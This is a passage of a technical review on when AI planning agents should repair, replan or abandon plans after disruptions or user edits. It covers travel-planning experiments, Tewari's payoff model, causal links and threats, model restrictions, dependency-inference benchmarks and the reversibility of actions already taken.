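| Method | Language model | Success, one disruption | Slots kept | Success, several disruptions | Slots kept |
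|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM–Z3 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 97.0% | 65% | 93.0% | 57% |
| LLM–Z3 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 84.6% | 65% | 85.5% | 57% |
| LLM–Z3 | Qwen 3.8 Flash | 91.0% | 65% | 84.0% | 57% |
| IPyHOPPER | none | 96.8% | 93% | 89.0% | 87% |
| iTIMO adapter | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 87.8% | 93% | 67.0% | 86% |
| iTIMO adapter | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.6% | 92% | 75.5% | 87% |
| iTIMO adapter | Qwen 3.8 Flash | 67.0% | 92% | 67.0% | 86% |

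With one disruption, replanning with Gemini solved 485 of 500 trips and repair with IPyHOPPER solved 484, but replanning made an average of 6.6 changes to the itinerary, while repair made one. With several disruptions, replanning solved 186 trips with about nine changes per trip, and repair solved 178 with about two.

Comparing only successful revisions could be misleading if the two methods succeeded on different trips. Yuan and colleagues therefore also compared the trips that both methods solved, and the gap was almost the same. On 346 trips with one disruption, replanning kept 64.7% of the slots and repair kept 92.7%. On 167 trips with several disruptions, replanning kept 57.3% and repair kept 86.8%.

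Replanning did worse with the other two language models, even though the constraint solver was the same. This is most likely because those models extracted the requirements less accurately. With DeepSeek, replanning fixed more of the solvable trips than the iTIMO adapter did (338 against 318), but the adapter scored higher overall because it correctly reported all 125 impossible trips, while replanning reported only 85.

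Fewer changes don't mean lower costs. The table below gives averages per trip, with Gemini as the language model for the two methods that need one.

| Method | Tokens, one disruption | Median time | Mean time | Tokens, several disruptions | Median time | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM–Z3 | 1,369 | 3.9 s | 5.1 s | 1,594 | 4.5 s | 6.5 s |
| IPyHOPPER | 0 | 2.0 s | 2.1 s | 0 | 2.3 s | 20.2 s |
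| iTIMO adapter | 23,469 | 13.0 s | 14.2 s | 67,631 | 30.8 s | 31.6 s |

The iTIMO adapter changed far less of the itinerary than replanning did, but it used about 17 times as many tokens for a single disruption and about 42 times as many for several. Tokens are the units of text that a language model reads and writes, and providers usually charge for them.

IPyHOPPER's mean time for several disruptions is about 20 seconds, and about 18 of those come from the 12 trips out of 200 that reached the 300-second limit. These timeouts also make up 12 of the method's 22 failures. On the other trips it averaged about 2.4 seconds. Repair was therefore usually the fastest method, but occasionally by far the slowest.

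Yuan and colleagues warn that these differences don't isolate the effect of repair, because the methods also differed in the feedback they received, the options they could consider and the number of attempts they had. IPyHOPPER considered replacements only for the disrupted slots, which helps explain why its successful repairs of single disruptions changed exactly one thing. LLM–Z3 had no instruction to stay close to the old itinerary, so the study shows what happens when a planner ignores the old plan. A replanner told to stay close to it might keep much more than 65%.

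Yuan and colleagues also reran 283 of the iTIMO adapter's single-disruption trips with DeepSeek after account-balance errors with the provider, and 43 of its trips with several disruptions with Gemini after other errors. The raw records for the adapter with Qwen are missing. These problems don't affect the comparison between replanning with Gemini and IPyHOPPER, which is more informative here.

### What carries over to user edits

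In the travel study, the disruptions changed what was available, but the traveller's request stayed the same. The methods also revised each itinerary before the trip began, so there were no completed steps to work around. The HTN experiments interrupted plans partway through, but they too changed only the world.

The finding most likely to carry over to user edits is that repair preserves more of the unaffected plan than replanning does. Repair starts from the existing plan and changes only the parts that fail, whatever caused the failure. If a user removes a hotel from an itinerary, an agent could mark that hotel as unavailable and run the same repair. It should then keep about as much of the rest of the itinerary as repair kept of the plans in the study.

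This translation works less well for other edits. If the user replaces one hotel with another, the agent needs a requirement to keep the new hotel, in addition to a constraint that the old one is unavailable. Otherwise it might choose a third hotel that fits the schedule better, and the itinerary would still pass every check in the study.

Repairing a plan with a task tree can also bring back a step the user deleted. If the only method for "analyse prices" is to convert the prices and then compute the changes, deleting the conversion (s4) makes s5 fail. IPyHOPPER would go back to "analyse prices" and apply the method again, which restores the conversion. To keep the step deleted, the agent would have to remove or change the method.

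IPyHOPPER and SHOPFixer start a repair only when they find an unmet precondition, so changing s1 to "European competitors only" wouldn't trigger one. SHOPFixer also can't handle a change of goal, unlike the method Fox and colleagues tested.

The time and token figures are harder to apply. IPyHOPPER's two-second repairs depend on trip-planning methods written in advance and a precise list of each action's preconditions. Many language-model agents have only a list of sentences, so a model would first have to work out the dependencies, which takes time and can introduce errors. The iTIMO adapter, in which a language model edits the itinerary directly, is closer to how such agents work, but it was the slowest method on a typical trip and used the most tokens.

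## When should an agent repair, replan or stop?

In the experiments above, repair preserved more of the plan, but replanning sometimes solved more of the problems. In *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon*, a single-author preprint dated November 2026, Tewari (2026) works out mathematically when each response is worthwhile. The paper covers disruptions such as a cancelled flight or a tool that stops responding, but not user edits. The older studies of when agents should rethink their plans don't cover user edits either, and neither do most of the recent experiments with language models.

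### Three payoffs and a threshold

After a disruption, the agent in Tewari's model can repair the plan, replan or abandon the goal. Each response has a payoff:

| Response | Payoff |
|---|---|
| Repair | V − Δ(d) − c_R(d) − σD_R(d) |
| Replan | V − c_P − σD_P |
| Abandon | W |

V is the value of completing the best plan still available, and d is the depth of the damage, meaning the share of pending steps affected. Δ(d) is the quality a repaired plan may lose compared with the best new one. c_R(d) is the penalty for the computing and delay a repair requires, and c_P is the same penalty for a new plan. D_R(d) and D_P are the distances of the repaired and new plans from the old one. σ, which Tewari calls the "stability price", is the penalty for each unit of plan distance, for instance because a supervisor has to check the changed step or another agent has to adjust to it. W is what the agent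 gets by stopping.

Tewari assumes that deeper damage makes a repair take more resources, lowers its quality and increases the number of steps it changes. Replanning takes the same resources at any depth, and a repair never changes more of the plan than replanning does. The payoff from repair therefore falls as the damage gets deeper, while the payoff from replanning stays level, so the two cross at most once. If a fresh plan is worth at least W, the agent should repair damage below the crossing point and replan above it. If a fresh plan is worth less than W, the agent should repair shallow damage and abandon the goal after deep damage.

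The threshold rises with the stability price and the cost of replanning. Putting the values from Tewari's example of a 30-step plan into the formulas gives a threshold of about 0.32 when σ is 0 and 0.65 when σ is 0.25. Once σ reaches about 0.67, repair beats replanning at every depth.

### How far the damage spreads

The footprint of a broken step is the step itself plus every pending step that depends on it, directly or through other steps. The depth d is the size of the footprint divided by n, the number of pending steps. If one step breaks and each is equally likely to be the one, the average footprint is

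1 + R(G)/n,

where G is the graph of dependencies and R(G) is the number of pairs in which one step depends on the other, directly or indirectly. The 1 stands for the broken step, and R(G)/n is the average number of steps that depend on it.

| Six pending steps arranged as | R(G) | Average footprint |
|---|---|---|
| Six independent steps | 0 | 1 |
| Two separate chains of three | 6 | 2 |
| The price report (s3 to s8) | 14 | 3.3 |
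| One chain of six | 15 | 3.5 |

The price report is almost as fragile as a single chain, because only the chart and the summary are independent of each other. For a plan of n steps, the average footprint is (n + 1)/2 if the steps form one chain and (n/w + 1)/2 if they form w equal chains. A long plan split into w chains can therefore have roughly w times as many broken steps as a single chain of the same length before it reaches the threshold. Tewari recommends that planners favour parallel plans where the goal allows it.

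An agent could, for example, prepare the price report one competitor at a time, so that a failed download for one company wouldn't affect the others. This would help less with user edits, because users don't choose steps at random. Someone who doesn't want prices in euros would probably delete the conversion step for every competitor.

Tewari acknowledges that the footprint is an upper bound on the damage, because a substitute for the broken step may leave the later steps intact. For example, when the user deletes s4 from the original plan, the footprint contains s4 through s8, which is five of the six pending steps, a depth of 0.83. But rewriting s5 to use local currencies may be enough, in which case only s4 and s5 change and the depth is 0.33.

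The difference can change the decision. With the 0.65 threshold from Tewari's example, an agent that treated the whole footprint as damaged would replan, while one that first checked which steps needed changing would repair the plan.

### The break-even price

Suppose a fresh plan would be better than a repaired one if nobody minded the changes. Repair still wins if each changed step is expensive enough. Setting the two payoffs equal gives the break-even price:

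σ* = (Δ + c_R − c_P) / (D_P − D_R).

For the deletion of s4, rewriting s5 has a plan distance of 2 from the edited plan, and the fresh plan described earlier has a distance of 6. Suppose that repairing costs 1 and loses 3 in quality, perhaps because changes in several currencies are harder to compare, and that replanning also costs 1. The break-even price is then (3 + 1 − 1)/(6 − 2) = 0.75. If a completed plan is worth 10, the payoffs are:

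| Price per unit of distance | Repair | Replan |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5.0 | 6.0 |
| 0.75 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 1.00 | 4.0 | 3.0 |

Stopping can be better than either repairing or replanning. If stopping is worth 5, the agent should replan when the price is below about 0.67 and stop when it is higher. Repairing is never the best option in this case, although it is better than replanning at high prices.

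The break-even price rises as replanning takes less effort. If replanning took no effort in this example, the price would have to exceed 1 before repair was the better choice. Tewari then considers effortless replanning with a stability price of zero. Any repair that takes effort or loses quality is then worse than a fresh plan, so the agent should replan after every disturbance. When replanning is effortless, the only reason to keep a plan is that other people or agents rely on it, as Cushing and Kambhampati had argued informally in 2005. Tewari concludes that designers should penalize agents for each change to a plan, because agents that can replan easily will otherwise discard plans that people have approved.

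This conclusion depends on the assumption that replanning finds the best available plan. An appendix to the paper lets replanning fail some of the time, which has the same effect as a higher replanning cost. In practice, planning with a language model also takes time. *When Replanning Becomes the Bottleneck* (2026) describes robot agents whose prompts accumulate observations, failures and messages from other agents, so each call to the planner tends to be slower than the last. The paper adds a controller that decides whether a call is worth making and limits the call's length and delay.

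### Repeated edits

Tewari's second model covers a series of disturbances. It tracks the mismatch, which is how badly the plan fits the current situation, and the patch debt, which is the number of repairs since the agent last made a new plan. The model penalizes both in every period. A repair removes the mismatch but adds one to the patch debt, while replanning clears both.

Every revision takes effort, so the agent should tolerate a small mismatch and keep a plan it wouldn't choose if it were starting now. It should revise the plan when the mismatch becomes large enough to justify the effort. Each repair makes another repair less attractive relative to a new plan, so after several repairs the agent may do better to replan.

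In the price report, the user might delete s4, then add a competitor, then ask for quarterly prices. The agent could add a special case to s5 for each edit, but after three edits, a new plan designed for quarterly prices in local currencies might be simpler and less likely to fail.

If the harm from patch debt levels off, the best policy can be to keep repairing the plan and never rebuild it. Tewari assumes that every repair adds to the debt, but a repair that tidies up the plan could reduce it.

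Tolerating a mismatch is harder to justify when a user edit caused it. A plan that uses a slow website after the fast one fails still does what the user asked. But an agent that puts off applying an edit because revising the plan takes a lot of work is ignoring the user. The agent can reasonably tolerate side effects of the edit, such as the remaining steps being in an inefficient order.

### Does the model fit user edits?

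The stability penalty is the same for every changed step, whoever wrote it. Restoring s4 changes the edited plan less than rewriting s5 does, so raising the penalty favors restoring s4 even more. A penalty meant to protect the user's plan would therefore encourage the agent to undo the user's edit, unless the designer also treated the edit as a constraint.

Penalizing every change equally also ignores how much trouble each one causes. In experiments with several agents sharing an environment, Babli and colleagues found that two repairs at the same plan distance from the original could cause different numbers of failures for the other agents.

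Another difficulty is that giving up, breaking the goal down differently and handing the problem to a person all count as "abandon" and have the same value, W. After a user edit, these options are very different. The user is probably still at the screen and might answer a question about currencies in a few seconds. The agent could then continue with most of the plan.

Tewari's treatment of diagnosis fits this case better. An agent can spend effort finding out how deep the damage is before it chooses a response, but the information is valuable only if it might change the choice. Suppose the agent thinks repair is equally likely to be 3 units better than replanning or 2 units worse. Repairing without asking the user has an expected gain of 0.5 over replanning. Asking first lets the agent repair in the good case and replan in the bad one, which raises the expected gain to 1.5. The agent should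 therefore ask if the harm from interrupting the user is less than the difference of 1.

Users may also want a fresh plan, but the model can only penalize changes or treat them as neutral, not count them as a benefit. Someone who deletes four of the six pending steps may be rejecting the whole approach, in which case a repair that preserves the other two would keep steps the user doesn't want. And if the user rereads the entire plan after any revision, that effort gives the agent no reason to prefer repair. Tewari shows that this fixed effort cancels out because repair and replanning both require it.

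The evidence for the model is mathematical. Tewari checked the claimed results with a separate program, partly through 1.6 million evaluations of randomly generated cases, and found no violations. That supports the algebra, but Tewari didn't run experiments with deployed agents or fit the model to data.

Tewari compares the model loosely with published experiments. In the travel study by Yuan and colleagues, replanning with the strongest language model beat repair when a trip had several disruptions, as Tewari's model predicts for deep damage. But the margin was smaller than the number of trips on which repair timed out, so the time limit may explain the result. Tewari is affiliated with an investment firm that focuses on AI and discloses possible personal investments whose value the paper's themes could affect.

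### Deciding whether to reconsider

Before an agent chooses how to revise a plan, it has to decide whether to reconsider it at all. Researchers call this intention reconsideration, and much of their work builds on the philosopher Michael Bratman, who argued that plans help agents with limited time by settling questions in advance. Cariani's *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents* gives the example of a traveller who has booked a trip to New York to see a musical and can therefore ignore most other ways to spend the time. If a favourite artist then announces a concert near Washington, it may be worth reconsidering the trip, though the traveller could still decide to keep the original plan.

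Early experiments used Tileworld, a simulated grid where holes appear at random and the agent earns points by filling them. Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, compared agents that reconsidered at every time step, every few steps, or only after finishing their current goal. According to Cariani's review, agents that stuck to their goals did better when the world changed slowly, and those that reconsidered constantly did best when it changed very fast.

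*Principles of Intention Reconsideration* (Schut and Wooldridge, 2001) describes an agent that decides during the run whether to reconsider its plan. The agent estimates how much thinking would improve its next move, then subtracts the expected loss from the time spent thinking. If the result is positive, it reconsiders. Otherwise, it takes the next step in its plan. This agent outperformed agents with fixed policies in Tileworld, but the method requires a model of how the environment tends to change.

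A test for whether to reconsider a plan is useful only if it takes less work than the thinking it might save. Cariani points out that estimating the overall value of each alternative is almost as much work as deliberating, and proposes that an agent should reconsider when an alternative looks much better in some respect that the agent can check with almost no effort.

By this standard, a user edit is an excellent trigger. The agent doesn't have to estimate whether anything important has changed, because the user has just changed the plan. It should always reconsider after an edit, but it can limit how much it rethinks. Before calling a language model, it can follow the dependencies from s4, which takes almost no computation and shows that s5 to s8 may need attention.

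### How often should a language-model agent replan?

*Using Language Models as Closed-Loop High-Level Planners for Robotics Applications* (Wang, Karnik and colleagues, 2025) reviews robot planners that use language models and finds that most replan either after every action or only when an action fails. The planners' designers rarely justify the choice.

In *Learning When to Plan*, Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2025) tested the language model Llama 3.3 70B in a graph-search task and in Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft. They told it to plan at every step, at longer fixed intervals or never, and ran 100 trials in each environment. The model performed best in both when it planned at intermediate frequencies. In the graph search, it retraced its path most when it planned at every step.

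Paglieri and colleagues attribute this partly to instability. A series of imperfect plans can make an agent switch back and forth between subgoals, and the harm grows as the agent plans more often and its plans contain more errors. This weakens Tewari's claim about free planning. An agent whose new plans are unreliable has a reason to keep the old one even when planning uses no resources and nobody else relies on the plan.

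*PilotRL* (2025) reports the opposite result for a smaller model in BabyAI, a grid world with written instructions. When the model updated its plan every five steps instead of every step, its success rate fell by 14.96% and it needed more steps to finish. But updating at every step was part of the model's method, so the comparison probably favoured that frequency. The best frequency may therefore depend on the agent's training as well as the task.

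An agent can avoid many replans by waiting for a specific signal. *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (2026) describes an agent that replans when a partner's behaviour contradicts its expectations. It usually needed only a few replans per episode, while agents using simpler rules, such as replanning every ten steps, often needed tens or more than a hundred to earn similar rewards. Some of those rules led to higher scores in particular settings, but none did so consistently.

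*Towards Long-horizon Embodied Agents with Tool-Aligned Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports similar savings for robots. Replanning in response to progress signals took an average of 0.2 to 2 model calls per episode, compared with 57 to 110 for checking every five steps. The robots succeeded in 34% to 61% of the episodes in which they replanned, depending on the model that controlled them. A user edit also arrives at a definite moment, so an agent doesn't need to keep checking for one.

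A new plan can work better and still be less like what a person would write. In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026), web agents replanned once after exploring the sites. Perfect matches with human plans fell from 60.6% to 56.1% for plans in ordinary language and from 67.7% to 59.0% for plans in a formal planning language, but the agents completed significantly more of their subgoals. Replanning after a user's correction might likewise produce a plan that is easier to carry out but harder for the user to recognise.

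Telling an agent to decide for itself when to replan may not be enough. When Paglieri and colleagues instructed models to plan "only when necessary", they often planned either always or never. Training worked better. An 8-billion-parameter model that learned first from examples and then by trial and error in Crafter slightly outscored the 70-billion-parameter model without this training, with a reward of 0.387 against 0.379, while generating 85% fewer tokens.

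The trained agent also followed plans that people wrote during the game, and with their help it collected diamonds, which no agent had managed alone. People gave it new instructions, such as building a shelter, so it didn't have to work out how changing one step of an existing plan would affect the rest.

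## What breaks when a step is deleted, moved or rewritten?

The dependencies show which steps an edit might affect, but not what goes wrong in them. Partial-order planning has exact terms for these faults. It orders two steps only when one must come before the other, so the planner must record which steps rely on which. Researchers developed it for making plans, and its application to the price report here was worked out by hand. The experiments with language models at the end of this section used written instructions that no user had edited.

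### Causal links and threats

Younes (2003), in *Basic POCL Planning Algorithm*, defines a causal link as the planner's commitment that one step will supply a fact that another step needs. For example,

s4 —[prices in euros]→ s5

means that s5 will use the euro prices that s4 produces. A need without such a link is an open precondition. A link is under threat if a third step would make the fact false and could run between the two.

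Younes treats the starting facts as the effects of a dummy first step, and the goal as the preconditions of a dummy last step. The dummy last step helps with edits near the end of a plan. If the user deletes s8, which emails the report, every other step can still run, but the dummy last step has an open precondition because nobody has received the report.

Threats are easier to miss. Suppose that s3 fetches local prices, s4 overwrites them with euro prices, and the user adds a step just before the email, "Add a table of local prices". The local prices will be gone when the new step runs. A planner can remove a threat by running the harmful step before the step that supplies the fact or after the step that needs it. Here s4 can't run before s3, because it uses the prices s3 fetches, so the new step would have to move ahead of s4. The planner can also change the harmful step so that it preserves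 the fact. If s4 saves the euro prices in a separate column, the new step can stay where the user put it.

### What each edit can break

Deleting a step can leave preconditions open but can't create a threat, because a step that no longer runs can't undo a condition that another step needs. Without s4, only s5 has an open precondition, and the later steps will work if the agent finds a way to make s5 work.

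A step that looks useless can still supply a condition that another step needs. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (Krarup, Krivic et al., 2021) describes a simulated warehouse where a robot called Tom prepares two shelves and then drives away from the second one for no obvious reason. A user might well delete that last move. But another robot, Jerry, has to deliver a pallet to that shelf and can't reach it while Tom is there. When Krarup and colleagues removed the move, the planner had to give the delivery to Tom, and the plan took 23.5 time units instead of 20.

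Moving a step can put it before a step it depends on. A formal planner would reject a plan with s8 before s7, but an agent that just follows its list may send the report without a summary. Swapping s6 and s7 is harmless, since neither uses the other's result. A move can also create a threat, for example by putting a step that uses local prices after the step that overwrites them.

Rewriting a step amounts to deleting it and adding another in the same place, so it can cause any of these faults. It can also change what a result means without changing its name. Suppose s2 has already fetched this year's prices, which exclude sales tax, and the user rewrites s3 as "Fetch last year's prices, including sales tax". If the tax is 20%, a product that cost 100 euros before tax in both years will appear as 120 last year and 100 this year. Every step has its inputs and the plan looks complete, but the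 report will show a fall of about 17% in a price that didn't change.

A planner would detect this mistake only if its facts included whether the prices include tax. If the fact is just "last year's prices", the old link still appears valid.

### Three readings of a deletion

The right way to repair the broken link depends on why the user deleted s4. Besides the reasons given earlier, they may dislike how that step converts the prices.

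| Why the user deleted s4 | Repair | What the agent should record |
|---|---|---|
| They don't want prices in euros | Rewrite s5 to compare prices in local currencies | No pending step may produce prices in euros |
| The prices are already in euros | None | s2 and s3 supply prices in euros |
| They want euros, but not by this method | Add another conversion, such as one that uses each year's average exchange rate | No step may convert prices the way s4 did |

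The right repair depends on why the user deleted the step. Replacing s4 with a conversion at a better rate will satisfy someone who disliked the exchange rate, but for someone who wants local currencies, it restores the step they deleted in another form.

Krarup and colleagues discuss a similar ambiguity in questions. When someone asked the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robbed banks, he said that was where the money was. His answer explained why he chose banks over other places, but the questioner may have wanted to know why he robbed anything at all. A deletion likewise doesn't specify the alternative. The user prefers something to s4, but the edit doesn't show whether they want a different conversion or no conversion.

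The agent can sometimes rule out an interpretation of the edit without asking. Step s2 has already run, so the agent can check which currencies appear in the output. If every price is in euros, the conversion was probably unnecessary. If the prices are in dollars and yen, the agent can rule out that explanation and ask one question to decide between the other two: "Should I compare prices in local currencies, or convert them another way?"

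### Turning an edit into a constraint

Once the agent has decided what an edit means, it can add the edit to a formal planning problem. Krarup and colleagues developed a way to do this with users' questions about a plan. They showed 15 participants plans from three scenarios and collected 168 questions. Participants most often asked why the plan included an action at all (75 questions). They also asked why it used one action rather than another (35), why an action was missing (17), and about the order of two actions (10). Each of these questions implies an edit that the user might have made to the plan.

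Krarup and colleagues use the term model restriction for a planning problem Π with an added constraint φ, written Π × φ. Any plan that solves the restricted problem must also solve Π and satisfy φ. They express φ through extra facts, preconditions and goals, so an ordinary planner can solve the new problem.

| User's change | Change to the planning problem |
|---|---|
| Delete action a | Add the fact "a not done" to the starting state and the goal, and let a make it false |
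| Add action a | Add "a done" to the goal, and let only a make it true |
| Put a before b | Give b a precondition that only a can make true |
| Replace a with b at the same point | Simulate the plan up to that point, carry out b, and plan the rest from there |

When a user edits the plan during a run, the starting state would be the current state. After the user deletes s4, the fact "s4 not done" is true. Running s4 would make it permanently false, so the plan would miss its goal.

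A planner can satisfy such a constraint in ways the user didn't intend. In one of the warehouse examples, the user asks that Jerry unload the second pallet before the first. The planner satisfies this request by having Tom deliver the first pallet, so Jerry never unloads it. In the price report, a planner could satisfy "email before summary" by never writing the summary, unless the goal also required one.

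Added steps raise a similar problem. When a user asked for Tom to prepare an extra shelf, the planner had him prepare it but never use it. Krarup and colleagues devised a stricter version of the request that requires a chain of effects from the added step to a goal. Under this version, Tom put a pallet on the shelf and picked it up again, and the plan took 29 time units. The shelf now formally contributed to the goal, but the plan would still have worked without the detour.

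*Towards Explainable AI Planning as a Service* (2019) points out that the new plan may also change things unrelated to the request. The planner therefore still has to minimise the new plan's distance from the edited plan.

If the user doesn't want euros at all, forbidding s4 isn't enough, and the agent needs a rule that covers the whole plan. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, 2026) uses temporal logic for such rules. Its system translates "never bring kids shopping" into □¬at(kid, store), where □ means "at every point" and ¬ means "not". The equivalent here would be □¬have(euro prices).

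If a user deleted s4 because the prices were already in euros, no such rule captures the reason. Correcting the agent's mistake about the currency makes more plans possible, while a model restriction can only rule plans out.

### When no plan satisfies the edit

Some edits make the goal unreachable. In another warehouse example, the user replaces "Tom prepares shelf 6" with "Tom loads pallet 2". Both robots are then holding pallets, which they can put down only on prepared shelves. No shelf is prepared, and a robot can't prepare one while holding a pallet.

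Krarup and colleagues let the user choose whether to return to an earlier plan or try another constraint. They also note that a planner may run out of time or memory before finding a plan that exists. An agent should therefore distinguish between "no plan can respect this edit" and "I didn't find one".

A bare failure message isn't much help either way. Sreedharan, Srivastava and colleagues (2019), in *Why Couldn't You do that?*, explain failures by naming the first necessary subgoal that the planner can't reach. Their method has three stages:

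1. Ignore details of the problem until it becomes solvable.
2. In this simpler version, find the facts that every successful plan must make true, and the order in which they must become true.
3. Put back enough detail to make the problem unsolvable again, and test those facts in order until one is out of reach.

Suppose the original request was for price changes in euros, but the user deletes s4 because they don't want any conversion. Every plan for that request must get last year's prices, then have both sets of prices in euros, then calculate the changes. The edited plan can meet the first requirement but not the second. Telling the user "The report needs prices in euros, and the edited plan has no way to get them" is more useful than saying "I can't send the report".

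The agent also needs to show what the user could give up. Fouilhé and colleagues compute two kinds of set for this. A minimal unsolvable subset is a group of requirements that can't all hold, but dropping any one makes the rest possible. A minimal correction set is a group of requirements whose removal makes the problem solvable, with nothing removed unnecessarily. In their example, a parent wants to go shopping, cook dinner and take the children to a match. Dinner and the match clash, so the parent must drop one of them, but shopping can stay.

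In the price report, the user's edit rules out currency conversion, which conflicts with the requirement to show changes in euros. The user can withdraw the edit or accept a report in local currencies. If they have also moved the email ahead of the summary, that edit conflicts with the requirement that the emailed report include a summary. They must now drop either the edit or the requirement in each conflict, which gives four possible corrections. The number of conflicts and corrections can grow exponentially with the number of requirements, so an agent can't always list them all. *Iterative Planning with Plan-Space Explanations* (2020) suggests concentrating on the latest change that made the problem unsolvable, so that users can judge the decision they have just made.

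### A checking procedure

These ideas suggest a procedure for an agent to follow after an edit:

1. Apply the edit exactly as the user made it, using ordinary code and not a language model.
2. Work out the dependencies again. For every fact that a pending step or the goal needs, find the latest earlier step or existing fact that supplies it, and check that nothing in between destroys it.
3. List the needs that nothing supplies, and any results that the edit may have given a new meaning.
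4. Propose the smallest changes that fix these problems and respect the edit.
5. Report any problem that no such change can fix, along with the requirements that conflict.

| Edit | What the check finds | Smallest fix that respects the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Delete s4 | s5 needs prices in euros | Depends on why the user deleted it |
| Move s8 before s7 | s8 needs the summary | Send the report without it, then email the summary |
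| Swap s6 and s7 | Nothing | None needed |
| Rewrite s3 to include tax | s4 receives one set of prices with tax and one without | Fetch this year's prices with tax as well |

Finding the smallest fix can be slow, so the program in *Plan Repair* (van der Krogt and de Weerdt, 2004) searches only a limited set of combinations of steps to remove, chosen by following the dependencies. It first considers removing single steps at the beginning or end of the plan. If it finds no valid plan, it also removes the steps directly linked to them, then the next layer, and so on. At each stage it estimates whether a planner could fill the gap.

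After s4 was deleted, the agent would first try replacing s5 alone. If that failed, it would also replace the chart and the summary, and then the email if necessary. Van der Krogt and de Weerdt found this approach faster than planning from scratch on 60 problems from an existing benchmark, in which a robot carries balls between rooms, but their program didn't have to preserve anyone's edit.

### Can language models find the dependencies?

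The procedure needs to know what each step uses and produces. When a plan is a list of sentences, a language model has to infer this. An early test, *CaT-BENCH* (2024), asked models 4,260 questions about 57 plans, such as whether a cook must add ground almonds before stirring the mixture. The models often did little better than chance. Asking them to explain their answers raised the F1 score from 0.49 to 0.7. F1 has a maximum of 1 and falls with both missed dependencies and false alarms.

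Later benchmarks cover more kinds of text. *FABLE* (2025) tests whether models can follow the flow of data through recipes, travel routes and automated plans. The automated plans are formal action sequences translated into English, with each action's role preserved.

The most recent large test is from October 2026. Rahmani, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *StepBench*, took 6,885 procedures from the instruction site wikiHow and tested 12 models in 14 configurations. Three of the tasks resemble what an agent must do after an edit:

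| Task | Best score | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the missing step from four options, with the gap marked | 78.2% | Gemini 3 Flash |
| Find a step that came from another procedure | 71.1% | Gemini 3 Flash |
| Put shuffled steps back in order | 63.0% | GPT-5.6 Sol |

Longer procedures were much harder to reorder. GPT-5.6 Sol recovered the order of 86.8% of two-step procedures, where guessing would succeed half the time, but only 33.1% of those with nine or more steps. But Gemini 3 Flash was better at spotting the wrong step in longer procedures. It succeeded in 68.5% of four-step procedures and 80.3% of those with nine or more, perhaps because a longer procedure gives more clues about what belongs.

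The reordering scores probably understate how well models understand dependencies. Rahmani and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if it matched the original order exactly, so harmlessly swapping s6 and s7 would count as a failure. Most annotators also judged only 81.5% of a sample of 200 reference procedures to be correct.

An agent responding to an edit has an advantage over the models in these tests because it can identify which step changed. The missing-step task marks the gap, so it resembles a deletion more closely than the wrong-step task resembles a rewrite. But a user's rewrite can be subtler than a step from another procedure. A model that detects an instruction from a different recipe might still miss a change from prices without tax to prices with tax.

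### Plans with declared inputs and outputs

Inference is unnecessary if each step declares what it uses and produces. In AMBIPOM, the graph-based prototype that He and colleagues built, every step has editable input and output fields. With fields like these, a program can find missing inputs by simple subtraction:

missing(s) = inputs(s) \ (existing results ∪ outputs of earlier pending steps).

If the user deletes s4, the formula gives "prices in euros" for s5 and nothing for the other steps. If the user moves s8 before s7, it gives "summary" for s8. If the user swaps s6 and s7, it gives nothing. The formula assumes that no step destroys another's result, so the program needs to check for such threats separately.

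The fields can also limit how far a revision spreads. When an AMBIPOM user selects part of a plan and asks for a change, the language model receives only that part and its inputs and outputs. The replacement has to accept the same inputs and produce the same outputs, so the rest of the plan can stay as it is. But if the user wants local currencies throughout the report, the outputs have to change too, and requiring them to stay in euros would prevent the right repair.

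When a plan is a free-text list, a model that is usually right about whether one step depends on another can still be wrong about the plan as a whole. Six pending steps form 15 pairs. If the model judged each pair correctly 95% of the time and its errors were independent, it would get all 15 right only about 46% of the time. With nine steps there are 36 pairs, and the figure falls to about 16%. Real errors are unlikely to be independent, so these figures are only illustrative.

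Declared fields reveal a change only if their labels are specific enough. A field that records the year, currency and tax basis will show that the user has added tax, but one called "last year's prices" won't. More detailed labels take longer to write and can raise false alarms when a difference doesn't matter.

A language model could write the labels when it first drafts the plan, and ordinary code could check them after each edit. The model can still mislabel a step, but the user can see and correct the label before the agent relies on it. Fouilhé and colleagues divide the work similarly, using language models to translate the user's words into formal goals and questions and to turn the answers back into plain language, while a planning algorithm works out which goals conflict.

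## What if the edit affects work already done?

The checks in the previous section look for faults in the pending steps, but an edit can also conflict with work the agent has already done. If the user deletes the email step after the agent has emailed the report, changing the plan won't unsend it. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang) studies agents that receive a revision partway through a task. The revisions are typed instructions and the tools are simulated, but the user makes the change during the run, as with a plan edit.

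An agent's state can be split into two parts. The epistemic state is what the agent knows, which is mostly the text in its context. The agent can always discard this by cutting the context back to an earlier point. The world state is what the agent has changed outside itself, such as files, bookings and messages, and some of those changes are permanent.

### Four classes of action

| Class | Can the agent undo it? | Example |
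|---|---|---|
| Idempotent | There is nothing to undo, because the world hasn't changed | Reading a web page |
| Reversible | Yes, exactly | Creating a file, which the agent can delete |
| Compensable | No, but a follow-up action can make the result acceptable | Booking a ticket, which the agent can cancel for a fee |
| Irreversible | No, and compensation is impossible or too expensive | Settling a payment |

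"Idempotent" usually means that repeating an action has no further effect. Setting a price to 10 euros is idempotent in this sense, even though it can change the price the first time. Zhai and colleagues use the word only for actions that leave the world unchanged, so "read-only" would be clearer.

The classes come from database research. In 1987, Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed "sagas", which split a long transaction into smaller ones and give each a compensating action. As *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) points out, compensation is a separate operation that needs its own permissions and can fail. It may also leave some consequences in place. The agent may not know whether it has anything to compensate for, because an error message from a server doesn't prove that the action failed.

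*SagaLLM* (2025) applies sagas to language-model agents. It saves each action's inputs and outputs so the agent can work out what to reverse, and it uses a dependency graph to coordinate several compensations. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) objects that SagaLLM relies on a language model to find each tool's compensating operation, which the model could get wrong.

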